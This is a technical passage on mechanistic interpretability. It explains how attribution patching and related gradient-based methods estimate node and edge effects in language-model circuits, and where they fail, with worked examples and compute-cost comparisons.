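Attention often produces this situation. Suppose a head divides its attention between two keys. The weight on the first key is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between the two keys' attention logits. On the clean input $z = 8$, so the head puts 99.97% of its weight on the first key. On the corrupted input $z = -1$, and the weight is 27%. The true change is

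$$\sigma(-1) - \sigma(8) = 0.269 - 0.9997 \approx -0.73.$$

The slope of $\sigma$ at 8 is 0.000335, so the gradient estimate is $-9 \times 0.000335 \approx -0.003$. This is more than 200 times too small, so a pruning step would almost certainly delete the key.

Finer nodes reduce this error when each is patched alone. Suppose the key gets its value from 18 neurons, each of which lowers $z$ by 0.5 when patched. Patching one neuron moves $z$ from 8 to 7.5 and changes the weight by −0.00022. The gradient predicts −0.00017, which is fairly close. But patching all 18 changes the weight by −0.73, while their individual effects add up to only −0.004. AtP and activation patching now agree, but both miss the mechanism, so a good match between estimated and true single-neuron effects doesn't show that either method has found it.

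### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients (IG) average the slope over several points between the two values, so a flat region at one end can't determine the whole estimate. With $N$ steps, the version that Marks and colleagues use is

$$\hat{I}_\text{IG}(n) = (n_\text{corr} - n_\text{clean})^\top \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \nabla_n m \,\Big|_{\,\frac{k}{N} n_\text{clean} + \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right) n_\text{corr}}.$$

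They use $N = 10$. In the attention example, the ten points run from −1 to 7.1 in steps of 0.9. The average slope at these points is 0.090, so the estimate is $-9 \times 0.090 \approx -0.81$. This is 11% too large in magnitude because the grid includes the steep end of the curve and stops just before the flat end, but pruning with any sensible threshold would now keep the key.

The ten steps multiply the compute by more than ten. To isolate the effect of a node in layer 3, we have to change its value while keeping everything before it clean. If a node in layer 2 changed at the same time, layer 3 would receive a different input. Nodes that don't depend on each other can share a run, but each later stage of the model needs its own runs. The compute therefore grows with both the number of steps and the serial depth, which is the number of stages that must run one after another.

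Marks and colleagues put dictionaries on the embeddings of Pythia-70M and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of its six layers. Attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, so there are 13 stages, and ten steps take about 130 forward and 130 backward passes per pair of prompts. This was feasible because the model is small.

A stricter version of IG moves only one node at a time. With enough steps it converges to the exact patching effect, but it takes $N$ forward and backward passes for every node. For the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate that this takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor. Patching each head directly would give the exact answer in 1,024 forward passes, so this version is useful only for checking other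 estimates.

### RelP

*RelP* (2025), short for relevance patching, keeps AtP's formula and its single backward pass, but the backward pass computes coefficients from four rules instead of the gradient.

- **Normalisation:** treat the factor that rescales the residual stream as a constant.
- **Activation functions:** write the function as $f(z) = z \cdot \frac{f(z)}{z}$ and freeze the ratio $f(z)/z$, which acts as a gate, at its clean value.
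- **Attention:** freeze the attention pattern.
- **Products:** where the model multiplies two computed values, as gated MLP blocks do, give each factor half the usual coefficient. This is the half rule. Without it, each factor of $y = uv$ would get credit for the whole of $y$, and the two together would get $2y$.

The rule for activation functions helps where the gradient vanishes. GeLU, the activation function in GPT-2, has a flat minimum near $z = -0.75$. If patching moves $z$ from there to 1, the output rises by 1.01, but the gradient predicts a rise of about 0.001. The frozen ratio is 0.227, so RelP predicts $1.75 \times 0.227 \approx 0.40$, which is still too low but much closer.

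Freezing attention has the opposite effect. It leaves out whatever determines where a head attends, as in the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues, so RelP's score in the two-key example is exactly zero.

Freezing the normalisation factor isn't always an improvement. Kramár and colleagues analysed a toy model consisting only of a normalisation step. Freezing the factor reduced the error in nearly all cases where the clean and corrupted vectors were more than 60° apart, but often increased it when the angle was small. A single neuron barely changes the direction of the residual stream, so it falls in the small-angle group.

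The experiments are consistent with this. *RelP* compares both methods with activation patching on 100 name-prediction prompts in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. RelP comes closer to the true effects, particularly for the residual stream and whole MLP outputs, which are large nodes. Arora and colleagues later found that RelP also makes neuron circuits smaller.

### Cancellation

AtP can also fail when the curves are mild, if a node's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a node raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

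Kramár and colleagues found neurons like this in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model. They divided the direct effect by the total effect for three of the neurons that AtP had missed most badly. This ratio is 10 in the example above. Two of the neurons had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect paths.

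### Two repairs: the query-key fix and GradDrop

Kramár and colleagues combine a repair for saturation and one for cancellation under the name AtP\*.

The query-key fix recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. For a query node, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, computes the new attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by their gradient. In the two-key example, this gives the correct −0.73 times the effect of the attention weight on the metric. Keys are harder because each one affects every later query. A naive method would take compute that grows with the cube of the prompt length, but changing one key rescales the weights on all the other keys by the same factor, and using this fact reduces the growth to the square. For all queries and keys together, the fix takes less compute than two forward passes.

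The fix corrects only the scores of the query and key nodes. If a neuron in an earlier layer acts through a saturated key, its gradient still passes through the flat part of the curve, so the fix doesn't help with a circuit of MLP neurons.

GradDrop deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, so that paths through the layer contribute nothing. With $\hat{I}_\ell(n)$ for the estimate without layer $\ell$, the new score on one pair of prompts is

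$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big|\hat{I}_\ell(n)\big|.$$

Suppose the indirect effect in the cancellation example runs through a single later layer of a 12-layer model. Dropping that layer leaves an estimate of 1.00, dropping the node's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The GradDrop score is $(1.00 + 0 + 10 \times 0.01)/11 = 0.10$, which matches the true effect only by coincidence. GradDrop keeps the score from vanishing, but it doesn't measure the effect more precisely. If AtP had correctly estimated 0.10, GradDrop would have raised the score to 0.18.

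The table shows the number of passes for one pair of prompts, where $n$ is the number of nodes, $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the serial depth. The last column applies the formulas to the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small, where $L$ and $d$ are both 12.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | All neurons of GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | $n + 2$ | 0 | 36,866 forward |
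| AtP | 2 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| AtP with query-key fix | equivalent of under 4 | 1 | does not apply |
| AtP with GradDrop | 2 | $L + 1$ | 2 forward, 13 backward |
| IG with 10 steps, one stage at a time | $10d + 2$ | $10d$ | 122 forward, 120 backward |

Reusing intermediate results can cut GradDrop's extra passes from $L$ to the equivalent of $(L+1)/2$, or 6.5 for GPT-2 small.

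### Check the top nodes and look for missed ones

Even poor estimates can be useful if they rank the important nodes near the top. Kramár and colleagues use AtP as a filter. They sort the nodes by score, then activation-patch them one at a time from the top, a step they call verification. Patching the top 1,000 nodes takes 1,000 forward passes, however many nodes the model has.

Verifying the top-scoring nodes by patching them reveals false positives, which have high scores but no real effect. False negatives can remain among the low-scoring nodes, which this check doesn't patch, so Kramár and colleagues test random subsets of those nodes.

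1. Set aside the top nodes, for example the 1,024 with the highest scores.
2. Choose a random subset of the rest, with a small probability for each node (they tried 1% and 3% when they used the same sampling to rank nodes).
3. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the effect.
4. Repeat with new subsets. For each node, compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average of those that don't.

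Each run gives some evidence about every remaining node. A statistical test then turns the averages into an upper bound on these nodes' effects. For example, it might show with 99% confidence that no node outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than some value $\theta$. More runs tighten the bound.

The test assumes that effects roughly add up. When nodes interact in pairs, the estimate for a node is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions, so the probability has to be small. Even a tight bound applies only to individual nodes, so the test would classify the 18 neurons that jointly control a saturated key as harmless.

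### Results on Pythia-12B

Kramár and colleagues measured how many forward passes AtP and several more efficient forms of direct patching take to find and verify the most important nodes. One method patches random subsets of nodes and ranks the nodes by average effect. Another patches nodes in fixed blocks and then searches the blocks with the largest effects. AtP needed the fewest passes, and the other methods all needed fewer than patching the nodes one by one in random order.

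One test of MLP neurons used the prompt "City: Barcelona, Country:" with Beijing as the corrupted city. Plain AtP ranked a few neurons with large effects very low, and GradDrop substantially raised the ranks of the worst cases. For attention nodes on the same prompt, most of the missed nodes were queries and keys, and the query-key fix recovered most of them. When Kramár and colleagues aimed to find only 90% of the important nodes instead of all of them, the search took less compute, which shows that the nodes AtP\* still missed were a small minority.

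AtP did only slightly worse on a pair of unrelated text fragments, where the corrupted input isn't a careful control and the patches change many things at once. The results also held across 120 name-prediction pairs for attention nodes and, for neurons, 100 pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an". Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so averaging over many prompts removes much of it, and GradDrop helped less on these sets. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts. For a set of prompts they recommend the query-key fix for attention nodes and plain AtP for neurons.

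Kramár and colleagues tested how well the estimates rank nodes. They didn't check how close the estimated effect sizes were to the true ones, which matters if a later step prunes the graph at a fixed score. They got these results by patching corrupted values into clean runs, but when they patched in the opposite direction (denoising), AtP\* did notably worse on name prediction, and they had no satisfactory explanation.

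### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang estimate the error itself by taking the Taylor expansion one term further. Let $\delta$ be the change in the node's value and $H$ the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that node. Then

$$I(n) = \underbrace{\nabla m \cdot \delta}_{\text{AtP}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta}_{\text{correction}} + \text{remainder}.$$

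The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but the correction requires only the product $H\delta$, which a second backward pass computes by differentiating the scalar $\nabla m \cdot \delta$. Zhang and Wang measured a running time 2.8 to 2.9 times that of AtP.

For large patches, they divide the path into $K$ equal steps and correct at each one, so the bound on the remaining error shrinks as $1/K^2$. The two-key example shows why this can be necessary. One step gives −0.017, hardly better than the gradient alone, because the curve's slope and curvature are both close to zero at $z = 8$. Five steps give −0.77.

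#### How much the errors fall

The table shows Zhang and Wang's median errors for Pythia-410M, relative to the true effect.

| Node | AtP | With one-step correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| Neuron, before the nonlinearity | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neuron, after the nonlinearity | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Whole residual stream at one position | 45.4% | 13.6% |

Across all the models tested, the correction reduced the typical error by 72–90% for heads, by 56–67% for neurons before the nonlinearity and by only 2–7% for neurons after it. Neuron circuits usually use neurons after the nonlinearity, which AtP already scores about as accurately as it scores heads.

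The errors are larger for the nodes with the largest effects. Zhang and Wang report the error for the top five heads as a share of the range of true effects. On name prediction in GPT-2 small, this error falls from 18.1% with AtP to 12.0% with one step and 3.0% with five. On factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B, it falls from 51.7% to 40.7% even with five steps. On name prediction in Pythia-410M, a single step overshoots and raises the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, and five steps reduce it to 18.0%.

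The correction also did better than AtP\* in a direct comparison, with a 77% reduction for heads against 34%. But the comparison may not be fair, because Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP\*. They describe its GradDrop as suppressing components whose activation region changes, while the original GradDrop drops one layer at a time.

#### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of AtP's error comes from the network downstream of the node, not from the node's own nonlinearity. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature of a neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction that used only the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

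For heads and for neurons after the nonlinearity, the conclusion has to be true, because only the downstream network lies between the node and the metric. For neurons before the nonlinearity, their own table suggests the opposite. The median error is 35.2% before the nonlinearity and 4.3% after it, and the neuron's own activation function is all that lies between the two points. The failed local correction is also weak evidence. If $a = f(z)$ is the neuron's activation, the chain rule gives

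$$\frac{d^2 m}{dz^2} = m''(a)\, f'(z)^2 + m'(a)\, f''(z),$$

so the activation function's curvature $f''(z)$ counts only after multiplication by the downstream gradient $m'(a)$. The correction that Zhang and Wang tested leaves that factor out.

#### What the correction costs

The main text gives the number of backward passes per head, while an appendix describes two backward passes for all heads together. Correcting one head separately takes a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas patching that head takes only one forward pass and gives the exact effect. The correction is therefore useful only if it handles all nodes at once.

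If $\delta$ contains the changes in all nodes, node $i$'s part of the product is $\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j$. This sum includes the node's own curvature term, where $j = i$, and its interactions with every other node. Single-node patching leaves out those interactions, so the result is a different quantity from the patching effect, though the interactions may be worth knowing for a circuit.

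Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, to identify the estimates that need correcting:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\nabla m \cdot \delta|}.$$

$\tilde{R}$ measures the size of the correction relative to the AtP estimate. Near 0 the estimate is probably sound, and near 1 the missing term is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but 64% of the flagged estimates were false alarms. In one experiment on GPT-2 small, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the benefit with 28% of the compute. The actual saving is smaller, because the numerator of $\tilde{R}$ is twice the one-step correction, so computing the score already requires computing that correction. Flagging therefore saves compute only if the follow-up is more intensive, such as a five-step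 correction or a real patch.

#### Recovering the right heads

On name prediction in GPT-2 small, AtP's 20 highest-scoring heads include 19 of the true top 20, and the one-step correction brings this to all 20. For the top 10, the correction raises the count from 8 to 9. The ranking as a whole hardly changes, and most of the gain comes from heads near the cut-off. Head 11 in layer 4, which belongs to the handmade circuit of Wang and colleagues, ranks 7th by true effect, at 0.77. AtP gives it a score of 0.17 and ranks it 27th, so a circuit made of the 26 highest-scoring heads would leave it out. The correction raises its score to 0.40 and its rank to 12th.

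Five-step correction raises the overlap for the top five heads in GPT-2 small from 70% to 83% on the task of completing a range of years. In all these comparisons, the "true" heads are those that activation patching ranks highest, so the comparisons measure agreement with single-node patching, not with an independently known mechanism.

### Use a few exact patches to correct the rest

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) avoids second derivatives. Verification measures the exact effect of each node it patches, which also gives the exact error of that node's AtP estimate. On a single prompt, many of these errors have the same sign, so a small sample can correct the estimates for unpatched nodes.

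Their method, Guided-AP, patches 256 neurons per layer. It draws some of them evenly from eight bands of estimated effect size, takes the median error in this sample, and adds it to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't patch. It uses the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma-2-9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons, Guided-AP had 17% less error on name prediction, 20% less on subject-verb agreement and 26% less on factual prompts than verification alone did in the same running time.

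The correction needs the even sample. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the total error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on agreement. The top neurons have unusual errors, which are a poor guide to the errors of the others.

How much time this saves depends on the task. On name prediction, reducing the total error in a layer to 1% of the total effect takes 2,416 patches per layer and 16.4 seconds with verification alone, but 2.1 seconds with Guided-AP. On agreement, 32 ordinary patches are enough and take 0.4 seconds, so the extra sampling is unnecessary.

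The correction helps less with choosing a circuit's nodes than one would expect from these figures. Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate doesn't change their order, though it can slightly change a ranking by absolute value, and both methods already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The correction is more useful when the size of the effects matters, such as when comparing them with a fixed threshold.

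### Dictionary features and the early layers

Most of the evidence so far concerns heads and neurons. Direct patching is a more realistic alternative for features, because only the active ones need testing.

Marks and colleagues compared AtP with exact patching for SAE features and error nodes in Pythia-70M, on 30 sentences where a relative clause separates the subject from the verb. AtP's estimates were generally good, but it scored nodes too low in the layer 0 MLP and in the residual stream of the early layers. IG improved those scores considerably, and Marks and colleagues used it for their circuits.

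Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 features in each of layers 5 and 9 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. AtP's estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the true effects, and the second-order correction reduced the small remaining error by 81–86%. The test doesn't cover the early layers where Marks and colleagues found the problem. It also leaves out the error caused by nonlinearity in SAE encoders, such as a cut-off below which a feature is zero. This nonlinearity adds curvature wherever one node's effect passes through the encoder of a later feature. Zhang and Wang leave measuring this error to future work, and Zhang and colleagues haven't tested Guided-AP on sparse features.

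Errors in the early layers are easy to overlook because the usual tests of a finished circuit often skip those layers. Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since early features tend to respond to specific words that may not appear in the test sentences. *RelP* leaves the first third of each circuit out of its evaluation for the same reason. A circuit missing its early nodes because of low AtP scores could therefore do well on both tests.

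## Score edges only where they are needed

A node score shows that a unit matters but not which other units it interacts with. For whole components, the passes that score the nodes can also score every edge. For neurons and dictionary features, there are too many edges, and many need their own backward pass, so most methods choose the important nodes first and score only the edges between them.

### Edge attribution patching

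Syed and colleagues estimate the effect of patching an edge with a gradient, as AtP does for nodes, and call the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component $u$ to an input of component $v$, the score is

$$\hat{I}(u \to v) = \big(u(x_\text{corr}) - u(x_\text{clean})\big)^\top \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}\right|_{x_\text{clean}}.$$

The first factor depends only on the upstream component and the second only on the downstream one, because the input of $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs. A small change to one term of the sum affects the metric exactly as the same change to the whole sum would, so all edges into $v$ share one gradient.

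Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and an early MLP block's output changes by $(1, -2)$ between the two inputs. If the gradient at the value input of a later head is $(0.3, 0.1)$, the edge to that head scores $0.3 - 0.2 = 0.1$. If the gradient at the input of a later MLP block is $(-0.2, 0.4)$, the edge to that block scores $-0.2 - 0.8 = -1.0$, and computing this second score requires no new run of the model.

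EAP therefore takes the same three passes as AtP. In GPT-2 small, these passes give 157 output differences and 445 input gradients, and each of the 32,491 edge scores is the dot product of an output difference and an input gradient. The dot products take about 25 million multiplications per token position, less than a third of what the layers' weight matrices need in one forward pass. ACDC would run the model up to 32,491 times.

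EAP can't use the KL divergence from the full model's output, the metric that worked best for ACDC. That divergence is at its minimum, zero, on the clean run, so its gradient there is zero, and so is every EAP score. Syed and colleagues used task metrics such as the logit difference instead.

EAP's estimates are rough. On the small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared them with the results of actually patching every edge and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). From the fitted line, they concluded that EAP overstated the effects about twofold. The outliers they examined all started at the embeddings, where the metric changes nonlinearly as the patch moves from the clean value to the corrupted one.

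Even so, ranking edges by their EAP scores recovered handmade circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues recommend pruning with EAP first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges. This combination beat EAP alone on the documentation task.

### Why finer units break the shortcut

The EAP formula still holds for two neurons that communicate directly through the residual stream. If neuron $i$ writes in direction $w_i$ and neuron $j$ reads in direction $r_j$, the score is roughly

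$$\Delta a_i \,(w_i \cdot r_j)\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_j},$$

where $\Delta a_i$ is the change in the first neuron's activation and $z_j$ is the second neuron's value before the nonlinearity. Three passes supply everything that depends on the prompt.

The resulting table of scores can be impractically large. At four bytes per score, the scores for the $6.2 \times 10^8$ neuron edges of GPT-2 small take 2.5 gigabytes, and those for Gemma-2-2B take about 112 gigabytes. For Chinchilla with separate token positions, the table would take about 7 exabytes, or 7 million terabytes. A program could discard small scores as it goes, but it would still have to compute them.

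A second problem is that the backward pass from the metric doesn't supply a number needed to score edges that run through attention. If a graph makes attention heads part of the edges, then scoring an edge from a neuron at "parents" to a later neuron at "car" requires knowing how strongly the first neuron affects the second through all the heads between them. The backward pass gives only each neuron's total effect on the metric, by all routes together.

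A backward pass that starts at one neuron gives its gradient with respect to every earlier neuron, but each target neuron needs its own pass. On a 15-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 552,960 neuron nodes, so scoring all the edges would take about that many backward passes, compared with one for scoring the nodes with attribution patching (AtP).

### Filter nodes, then connect them

Marks and colleagues avoid most of this work by scoring all nodes first and dropping those below a threshold. Their Pythia-70M circuit for agreement across a relative clause has 86 nodes, so at most 3,655 pairs can be edges and at most 86 nodes can be targets.

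The filter can remove an important edge before anyone scores it. If a node's effects through two strong edges nearly cancel, its total effect is small, and the filter deletes both edges along with the node.

#### A product of gradients

Each surviving edge runs from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$. When no other node lies between them, its score is

$$\hat{I}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\, \nabla_u d \;\, (u_\text{corr} - u_\text{clean}).$$

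The factors, from right to left, are the change in $u$, the effect of $u$ on $d$, and the effect of $d$ on the metric. Marks and colleagues use integrated gradients for the nodes, but this formula uses gradients only at the clean input. Saturation can therefore give an edge a score near zero even when both of its nodes are scored correctly.

Edges from the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the next need a correction. The upstream feature can affect the downstream one directly, or through an attention or MLP feature in between. The gradient $\nabla_u d$ includes both routes, and the indirect one already has its own edges in the graph. Marks and colleagues subtract it:

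$$\hat{I}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \left(\nabla_u d - \sum_k \nabla_k d \;\, \nabla_u k\right)(u_\text{corr} - u_\text{clean}),$$

where $k$ runs over the intermediate nodes.

Suppose a "plural subject" feature affects a target feature in the next layer with a total gradient of 0.8. It also affects one MLP feature in between with a gradient of 0.6, and that feature affects the target with a gradient of 0.5. The indirect route accounts for $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, which leaves 0.5 for the direct edge. If the subject feature falls by 1 and the target's effect on the metric is 2 per unit, the direct edge scores −1.0. Without the subtraction it would score −1.6, and the graph would include the MLP route twice.

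The correction is complete only if the sum covers every intermediate node. If it leaves out nodes that the filter has deleted, the routes through those nodes still count toward the direct edge's score.

#### One backward pass instead of 512

A feature's activation is a single number, so one backward pass gives its gradient with respect to everything upstream. An error node is a vector with $d_\text{model}$ entries (512 in Pythia-70M), so computing $\nabla_u d$ for it directly would take one backward pass per entry.

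The score needs only the product $\nabla_d m \, \nabla_u d$, though, and not the full matrix of gradients. Marks and colleagues use the identity

$$A\, \nabla_u d = \nabla_u (A d), \qquad A = \nabla_d m \text{ held constant}.$$

One backward pass from the metric gives $A$. Multiplying $A$ by the error vector gives a single number, and a backward pass from that number gives the product for every upstream node. These two passes give the same result as 512 passes.

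The trick can't merge different target nodes in the same way. Adding up the numbers for two targets and running one backward pass would give the sum of their incoming edge scores, with no way to separate them, so compute still grows with the number of targets.

#### Stop-gradients on the error

Inserting an SAE into the model's computation creates a practical problem for gradients. The SAE's error is the original activation minus the reconstruction, $\epsilon = x - \hat{x}$. Adding the error to the reconstruction gives $\hat{x} + x - \hat{x}$, so the features cancel out. Automatic differentiation would correctly give every feature a gradient of zero, because any change in the reconstruction would change the error by the opposite amount.

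Marks and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to the error, which leaves its value unchanged in the forward pass but treats it as a constant in the backward pass. The features then get the right gradients, but earlier layers don't, because the stop-gradient also blocks one of the paths gradients take back to them. A "pass-through gradient" fixes this by copying the gradient from just after the SAE to just before it.

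### Freeze the nonlinear parts

Transcoder graphs use stop-gradients to make edges linear. The path from a feature in an early layer to one in a later layer passes through attention patterns, normalisation steps and MLP blocks, which are all nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. They replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features and error nodes, and put a stop-gradient on each MLP output so that the backward pass doesn't go through the block. The path then consists only of additions and matrix multiplications.

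The weight of the edge from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$ is then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\,\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J^{\blacktriangledown}_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}.$$

$a_s$ is the source's activation, $W_{\text{dec},s}^{\,\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $W_{\text{enc},t}$ is the direction the target reads. $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is the matrix of gradients between the source's and target's positions in the residual stream, with all stop-gradients in place. The sum is needed because a cross-layer feature writes to several layers. It has a single term for an ordinary transcoder feature, which writes to only one layer.

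When the source and target are at the same token and no attention path connects them, the formula reduces to the activation times a dot product, apart from the normalisation factor. Attention adds more terms. Suppose a "plural subject" feature at "parents" has activation 4.0, and a head at "car" gives "parents" an attention weight of 0.5. If the head's value and output matrices map the feature's direction to one whose dot product with the target's reading direction is 0.3, this path contributes $4.0 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ to the target.

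$J^{\blacktriangledown}$ adds up every such path, including those through several heads in a row. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, but a backward pass sums them without listing them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the procedure for one target:

1. Run the model once and save the attention patterns, normalisation denominators, feature activations and errors.
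2. Place the target's reading direction as a gradient at the point where the target reads the residual stream.
3. Run a backward pass through the frozen model.
4. At each earlier layer and position, take the dot product of the gradient with each active feature's writing direction, and multiply by the feature's activation.

This single pass computes every edge into the target. These edges, plus constant terms, add up to the target's preactivation, which is its value before the feature's own nonlinearity. The sum is exact only for the frozen model.

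It also holds only while the same features stay active. Suppose a feature switches off below 1.0, and its preactivation is 1.1. If an intervention removes an edge that contributes 0.2, the linear graph predicts an activation of 0.9, but the real activation is zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) tests a repair for SAE graphs, which predicts the scores after an intervention and uses them to reselect the active features. This reduced the error with publicly available SAEs and in every run with the paper's own SAEs, but the graphs took longer to build and use.

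### Expand the most influential nodes first

Computing a complete graph takes one backward pass per active feature. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active features per token position, which would mean about 1,500 passes for a 15-token prompt. That is far fewer than neurons would need, but the number grows with prompt length.

Batching makes these passes faster. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) stacks $B$ targets as if they were separate prompts in a batch, which reduces $n$ backward passes to $\lceil n/B \rceil$. For 1,500 targets in batches of 64, this takes 24 passes, though the total arithmetic stays the same.

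Not computing the incoming edges of most features saves more compute. Dunefsky and colleagues do this with a search over paths. Starting at the target, they compute every one-step extension of each path, keep the $N$ paths with the highest attributions, and repeat. They then merge the remaining paths into a graph. Because the search ranks each path separately, it can miss a feature whose influence is spread across many weak paths.

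Ameisen and colleagues rank features instead of paths. They score each feature by its indirect influence, which is its summed effect on the output along all paths found so far.

1. Compute the incoming edges of the output logits.
2. Estimate the influence of every feature found so far.
3. Compute the incoming edges of the $k$ most influential features that are still unexpanded.
4. Update the estimates and repeat until the graph has the desired number of expanded features.

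Suppose $k = 1$ and the first step assigns 50% of the influence on the logit to feature A, 30% to B and 20% to C. The search expands A and finds that feature D supplies 80% of A's input. D's influence is then at least $0.5 \times 0.8 = 40\%$, so the search expands D next, ahead of B. A feature that acts only through C has no influence in the graph until the search expands C. Estimates can only rise as the search finds more paths, and it most underestimates features that act through many minor intermediates.

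The ranking has some experimental support. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature and measured how much the model's output changed. A feature's indirect influence predicted the change better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

#### The 7,500-feature cap

Hanna and Ameisen used this approach in April 2026 to study whether Qwen-3 models plan words ahead. They built their graphs with the open-source library from *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). Each graph started from the smallest set of next tokens that covered 95% of the model's probability, up to ten tokens. They then expanded at most 7,500 features per graph and updated the influence ranking at intervals.

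They say they set the cap because the remaining features are unlikely to be important and larger graphs fit poorly in memory. A table of all pairs among 7,500 features has 56 million entries. Building a graph took from a few seconds for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to a minute or two for the one with 14 billion.

The share of active features that the cap leaves unexpanded depends on the dictionary and the prompt. If 1,500 features were active, the cap would leave none unexpanded. Li and Subramani found 2,600 active features per position, over all layers, for SAEs in Gemma-2-2B. At that rate, a 15-token prompt would have 39,000 active features, and the cap would leave about four-fifths of them unexpanded.

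#### When every pass is expensive

The saving matters more for models with many positions. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, built transcoder graphs for FLUX.1, an image generator that processes 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions together. They say that running a backward pass for every feature is infeasible, and they limit each graph to 1,000 passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 GPU, or 2.4 seconds per pass.

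The search starts from one chosen feature, such as one for a cat's eyes, and works backwards. When the budget runs out, it combines the edges from unexpanded features into "truncation-error" nodes instead of simply deleting those features, so the incoming edges of each expanded feature still add up to nearly the same total. Readers can then see how much of a feature's input the search did not explain.

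### Edges among the top 1,000 neurons

Arora and colleagues apply the filter to MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on the subject-verb agreement task. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, which form about $10^{11}$ pairs across layers even if each neuron is one node for the whole prompt. They treat a neuron at each position as a separate node and keep the 1,000 highest-scoring ones, which leaves at most $1{,}000 \times 999 / 2 \approx 5 \times 10^5$ candidate edges per example.

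With RelP, the weight of an edge is the source's activation times the gradient of the target in the linearised model. They turn this into a share of the output:

$$\text{flow}_{s \to t} = \frac{\text{RelP}_{s \to t}}{v_t} \times \text{RelP}_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the target's activation and $\text{RelP}_t$ its own importance score. If a source supplies 0.6 of a target's activation of 2.0, and the target's score is 0.5, the flow along the edge is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Without this step, a strong link to an unimportant neuron would rank above a weaker link to a crucial one.

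They compare three ways of computing the weights:

- **Integrated gradients**, with ten steps.
- **RelP for direct effects**, with stop-gradients on the MLP blocks between source and target. The score covers only routes that avoid other neurons.
- **RelP for total effects**, without those stop-gradients. The score includes routes through other neurons.

RelP for direct effects did best on both faithfulness and completeness. The version for total effects probably did worse because it gives high scores to edges that carry no direct influence. For example, if neuron A affects C only through B, the edge from A to C still gets a high score. Ranking by total effect therefore uses part of the edge budget on shortcuts that duplicate other edges.

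#### How many edges survived?

Arora and colleagues report more than 80% faithfulness with "only $\approx 10^5$ edges (10% of the candidate edges)". These figures don't agree, since $10^5$ is 20% of the maximum of $5 \times 10^5$ candidate edges, and fewer candidates would make the percentage higher.

There are two likely explanations. They may have kept 10% of the possible edges, or 50,000, and rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale. Or they may have divided by all $1{,}000^2 = 10^6$ ordered pairs, half of which run backwards and can't be edges. The circuit probably has between 50,000 and 100,000 edges, or 10–20% of the possible ones, which is far too many for a person to read.

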